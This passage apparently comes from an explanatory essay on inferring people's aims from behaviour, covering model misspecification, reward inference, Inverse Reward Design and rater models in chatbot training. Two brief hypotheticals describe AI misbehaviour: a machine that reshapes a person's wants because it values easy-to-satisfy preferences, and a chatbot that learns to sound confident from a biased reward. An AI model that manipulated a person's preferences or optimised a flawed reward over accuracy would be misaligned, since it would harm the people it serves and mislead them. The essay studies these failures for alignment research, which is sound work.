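Together, these inequalities give U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic). The result holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as she does no worse with the literal robot than she would without teaching.

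The literal robot therefore also has the better worst case, so a designer who uses maximin should build it. With the payoffs in the table, a designer who maximises expected payoff should instead build the pedagogic robot if more than 60 percent of owners teach. Minimising the largest regret favours the literal robot here (0.5, against 0.75 for the pedagogic robot), but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, since in another task the robot might gain much more from recognising a lesson.

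### A test with sixty people

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people recruited online moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. Participants knew which set applied and earned two cents a point. Some were paid only for their own moves. The others were told that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These people visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles to show the learner that they were safe.

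The robot had to guess from the moves which of the eight sets of rewards was true. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot should have had the advantage there, because it used one of the best available models of how people teach, with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations.

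One reason may be that many of the people asked to teach didn't teach much. The literal model was the better fit for 90 percent of the ordinary group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways that reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

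A blend of the two models, in which people sometimes teach and sometimes don't, predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone. But a robot that used the blend guessed the rewards no more accurately.

### Predicting better and inferring worse

Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring people's aims. Each person has one of two aims, A or B, and chooses one of three actions. Of the nine observations in the data, three come from people with aim A and six from people with aim B.

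| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with aim A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations with aim B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, aim A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, aim B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, aim B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, which is four times the probability model 2 gives them.

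Now use each model to infer the aims, starting with equal probabilities for A and B. Action 1 reveals aim A and action 3 reveals aim B under either model, so only the three people who took action 2 are in doubt. Model 1 gives each aim a probability of one half for these people, and the probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives a third to A and two thirds to B. One of the three has aim A and two have aim B, so the corresponding figure is 1/3 · (2/3)² = 0.148, and model 2 infers better. (The published proof has (2/3)³ here, a misprint that would reverse the result.)

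Model 2 does better in the example because its mistake about action 2 happens to make up for an error in the starting probabilities. The calculation starts with equal probabilities for the two aims, but twice as many of the observations come from people with aim B. The paper doesn't discuss this. If the robot started with probabilities of one third for A and two thirds for B, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128. When the starting probabilities and the model of behaviour are both right, no other model can do better on average.

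When models are imperfect, though, the one that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring aims, even from the right starting point, because much of what people do has nothing to do with their aims. Suppose that 90 percent of people walk briskly whatever their aim, and that people with aim A turn left 70 percent of the time and people with aim B 30 percent. One model has the right walking speeds but gives everyone a 50 percent chance of turning left. Another has the right turns but treats brisk and slow walking as equally likely. The first predicts better, with a log loss of 1.02 against 1.30, but it can't be used to infer anyone's aim. Inferences from the second are correct 70 percent of the time. A designer could fit a model directly for how well it infers aims, much as analysts train a model on payoffs, but the calculation is harder because every inference involves every candidate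 aim.

### What a wrong kind of error costs

These results don't make the exponential rule a safe choice in general. The theorem compares it with only one alternative, and people depart from it in many ways that have nothing to do with teaching. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several of these departures in *Human irrationality*. The standard planning formula values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes later. They changed one part of this formula at a time to simulate people who planned only a few steps ahead, overestimated their control over chance, expected good or bad luck, or minded losses more than they enjoyed gains.

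When the robot treated such people as merely noisy, it often inferred their aims so badly that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its starting probabilities. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead and walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one was out of sight. The robot inferred that she valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

A rough correction undid much of the harm. In many cases the robot did far better than with the exponential rule when it assumed the right type of error, even if it was wrong about the degree. It also helped if the robot treated a person as short-sighted but got the reason wrong, for example by assuming that she discounts the future steeply when she really stops planning after a few steps.

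People with known biases can reveal more about their aims than perfectly rational people do. In a driving simulation with four possible aims, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their aim, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them cut the robot's uncertainty by as much as ruling out two of the four aims. The robot gains this advantage only if it has an accurate model of the bias.

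Each of these simulated people made exactly one kind of error, and the robot's better model had the same form as the process that generated their behaviour. Milli and Dragan's participants were real people whose behaviour wasn't generated by a model, which may be why a more detailed model helped so little in their study. Chan and colleagues explain that they didn't use real people because a researcher must know a person's true aim to score an inference about it. Asking people for their aims doesn't solve this, because the researcher then has to assume how their answers relate to what they want.

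### How far a small error can spread

No model of people will ever be perfect, and in the worst case even a nearly correct one can lead a robot to infer an aim far from the person's true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, for tasks where an action can be any number in a range. For any set of observed actions and any model the robot might use, there could be a person who would naturally produce those actions and whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model in every situation, but whose true aim differs from the one the robot infers by more than 70 percent of the largest distance between any two possible aims.

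For example, suppose the robot has seen Maya set a dial to 0.3. She behaves just as the model assumes, except that if she had one unusual aim, she would be far more likely than the model assumes to choose a setting very close to 0.3. Because that range is so narrow, the quirk hardly changes her behaviour overall. But it makes the robot's only observation strong evidence for the unusual aim, which the robot's model does not account for at all. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived, since her quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

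They also prove a more hopeful result. Describe an aim by one or more numbers, such as the value of each type of outcome. If people's behaviour depends on these numbers smoothly enough, then

expected squared error in the aim ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between real behaviour and the model, and *c* measures how sharply behaviour responds to a change in aims. If D is 0.01 and *c* is 0.5, the error is typically no more than 0.2. If *c* is 0.005, the limit is 2, which is no help at all when the aim is a number between 0 and 1. So the guarantee is weakest where people with different aims behave alike. The smoothness condition (strong log-concavity) roughly requires that making chocolate more valuable to someone never makes a chocolate-lover switch to vanilla. It sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

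In their test with real people, ten volunteers steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the robot had to infer where the pad was. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed expert piloting put the pad in the wrong place. The robot's error shrank as the researchers shifted its model step by step from expert piloting to a program that imitated the volunteers. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to infer, and the series of models moved directly towards the right one. A designer who adds one bias at a time doesn't have such a series to work through.

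In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to Maya, but the robot infers that it is worth 0.01 less. The numbers are very close, but the robot will bring the wrong drink every time. It would bring the right drink if it inferred that tea was worth 100 more, even though that number is much further from the truth. Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank possible courses of action. Using this measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

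An earlier paper of theirs, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), showed which errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. If the robot assumes perfect rationality, none are. A robot that uses the exponential rule will still identify the best course of action as long as people take the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. But it can rank the remaining options correctly only if the rule is right about everything except β. Suppose someone likes A best and then B, but out of habit picks A half of the time, C 30 percent and B 20 percent. The robot will correctly bring her A, but when A has run out it will bring C instead of B.

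With any of the usual models, a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future can lead to wrong conclusions about their aims. If Maya takes a biscuit now over a better meal in an hour because she hates waiting, a robot that assumes she is patient will conclude that she likes biscuits more than meals. It will then order biscuits even when both would arrive together. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a slightly wrong rate to do less harm, but even a small error removes the guarantee of making exactly the right choice.

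### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from mistakes

In the gym example, Maya would go on 27 percent of days either if she valued a visit at 1 but it seemed 2 units worse beforehand, or if she valued it at −1 and made no systematic mistake. Her attendance record can't distinguish these cases, so the designer who gave the robot the correct model of her reluctance must have had another source of information. The employer has the same problem with *p*, the share of the cost of leaving a default that is real.

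In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, with all its biases. They showed that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can cover those too. Even predicting everything she will ever do would not be enough to tell us what she wants. They see this as a case of Hume's point that what is the case cannot, by itself, establish what ought to be.

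Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. Three of them fit every possible person: she wants to do exactly what she does and is perfectly rational, she wants the opposite and always chooses what is worst for her, or she wants nothing and acts from habit. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes her real aims and biases also produces one in which she has the opposite aims and works against them. The two programs are almost equally long, so scientists can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's aims from their exact reverse.

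They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, and all claims about length depend somewhat on the programming language.

Their example of reversed aims is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and trust his confidence. Her call fits either of these opposite aims, each paired with a sensible belief about Bob's hand. Examining how she reached the decision could show which aim she had, if we could be sure what each step in her reasoning stood for.

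People still infer one another's aims, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine will need some of these *normative assumptions* too. One example is Bernheim's rule for disregarding a choice when someone misunderstood her options. A designer might assume that what Maya says about the gym the day after a visit is a better guide to her aims than what she does on the way home from work. That is plausible, but her attendance can't confirm it.

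### Acting while the aim is uncertain

If some uncertainty about aims can't be removed, the machine should at least act as if it were there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed one way of doing this when a designer has written the reward by hand. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the situations she had in mind. In their model, the probability that she writes a given reward is proportional to

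exp(β · true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

Suppose the designer expects grass and dirt but never thinks of lava. She writes a reward that sends the robot to its target while keeping it off the grass. The robot would have behaved the same way in her tests whatever value she gave lava. Her reward is therefore no evidence about lava's true value, and the robot keeps its starting probabilities for it.

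The robot then has to plan. Suppose a path across lava saves 4 units of time, and crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected value crosses and expects to gain 4, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot apply maximin to the rewards it considered plausible, choosing the path with the best worst case. Crossing then scores −6, so the robot goes round. In their simulations it mostly avoided lava, even in a harder version where it received only raw sensor readings and no separate signal for lava. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on a program that first sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and target. The robot was looking for a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw readings, and it was harder to match such a sum to behaviour planned from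 the sorted labels.

The weakness of this caution is that it applies to everything new. The authors acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason as lava, and they suggest that it should ask. If asking reduces the reward by 1, asking about the path is worth 5 on average ((0 + 4 + 14)/3 − 1), because the robot then goes round only when lava is bad. That is better than crossing without asking or never crossing.

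The worst case also depends on what the designer treats as zero, as it did for the cautious lottery tax. Of the baselines the researchers tried, comparing each path with typical behaviour in the original situations worked best, though they suspected this was because the new maps were so similar to the old ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more troubling way for averages to go wrong. Suppose a machine can serve Maya as she is, for a value of 10, or change her into someone who wants only things that are easy to supply. Changing her is worth 1,000 if the new wants count as her real aims and 0 if they don't. If the machine puts the probability that they count at 2 percent, changing her has an expected value of 20, so a machine that maximises expected value would change her. A machine that planned for the worst case would leave her alone, because changing her could be worth 0.

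### Aims missing from the list

This kind of caution protects Maya only if something close to her true aim is among the candidates. Suppose the robot can describe terrain only by its brightness, and that grass is bright while dirt and lava are dark. The designer's reward gives dirt a high score, so every candidate that explains it gives dark ground a high score. The robot therefore crosses lava even when it plans with the candidate that scores lava lowest. It is also certain that lava is good, so it sees no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about a robot that sees terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue.

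The penalty for straying from a list of models failed in the same way when every model on the list ruled out what then happened. Here, too, the designer can check in advance whether any candidate could represent a strong dislike of something new. If, during use, no candidate makes the person's behaviour at all likely, the designer has reason to doubt the list before trusting the candidate that fits best.

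### People who rate a chatbot's answers

Developers of chatbots commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a reward to these ratings and train the chatbot to earn more of it. The usual model of the rater is the exponential rule for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

The problems described above also arise here. Suppose that raters care about accuracy, and a correct answer is worth 1 more to them than a wrong one. But they have no time to check facts, and a confident tone adds 1.5 to how good an answer seems. They will then prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 62 percent of the time, even if we generously assume that they notice the error as often as the rule implies. The fitted reward predicts these ratings perfectly, and another million ratings would confirm it, but a chatbot trained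 on that reward will learn to sound confident.

The developer could pay some raters to check the facts and measure how much less they reward confidence than other raters do. This makes the normative assumption that the checked ratings, rather than the unchecked ones, show what people want. That assumption is easy to defend here, but it would be harder to defend if the disputed quality were politeness or humour.

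Raters also differ. Suppose that 60 percent prefer answer A by 3 units and 40 percent prefer answer B by 10. About 57 percent of ratings will favour A, so a single reward fitted to everyone ranks A higher. But averaged over all raters, B is worth 2.2 units more. The developer has treated a varied population as one typical person, and predicting the overall share of votes more accurately won't correct that mistake. If the developer can tell the groups apart, separate rewards for each would show the disagreement. The developer would still have to decide how much each group's view should count.

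### Helping someone who is still learning

Even a program that has a person's aim exactly right can serve her badly if it has the wrong model of how she uses its help. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study a program that decides which tests a doctor should run before she estimates a patient's risk. The program and the doctor have the same aim, an accurate estimate. In their example, three test results should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to her average squared error, and including it adds the square of her mistake about the weight.

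| Tests the doctor sees | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient, if she learns a test's weight by using it once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 |

A program that did not model how the doctor reasons would show her all three tests, which for the first patient is worse than showing her nothing. A program with a perfect model of her present beliefs would hide the most informative test. If it kept hiding the test, she would never learn what it means, and from the third patient onwards her total error would be higher than if she had seen all three from the start. The program therefore needs to predict how she will change as well as how she behaves now. Hiding the test may still be better if she learns slowly or if the first patient is in danger.
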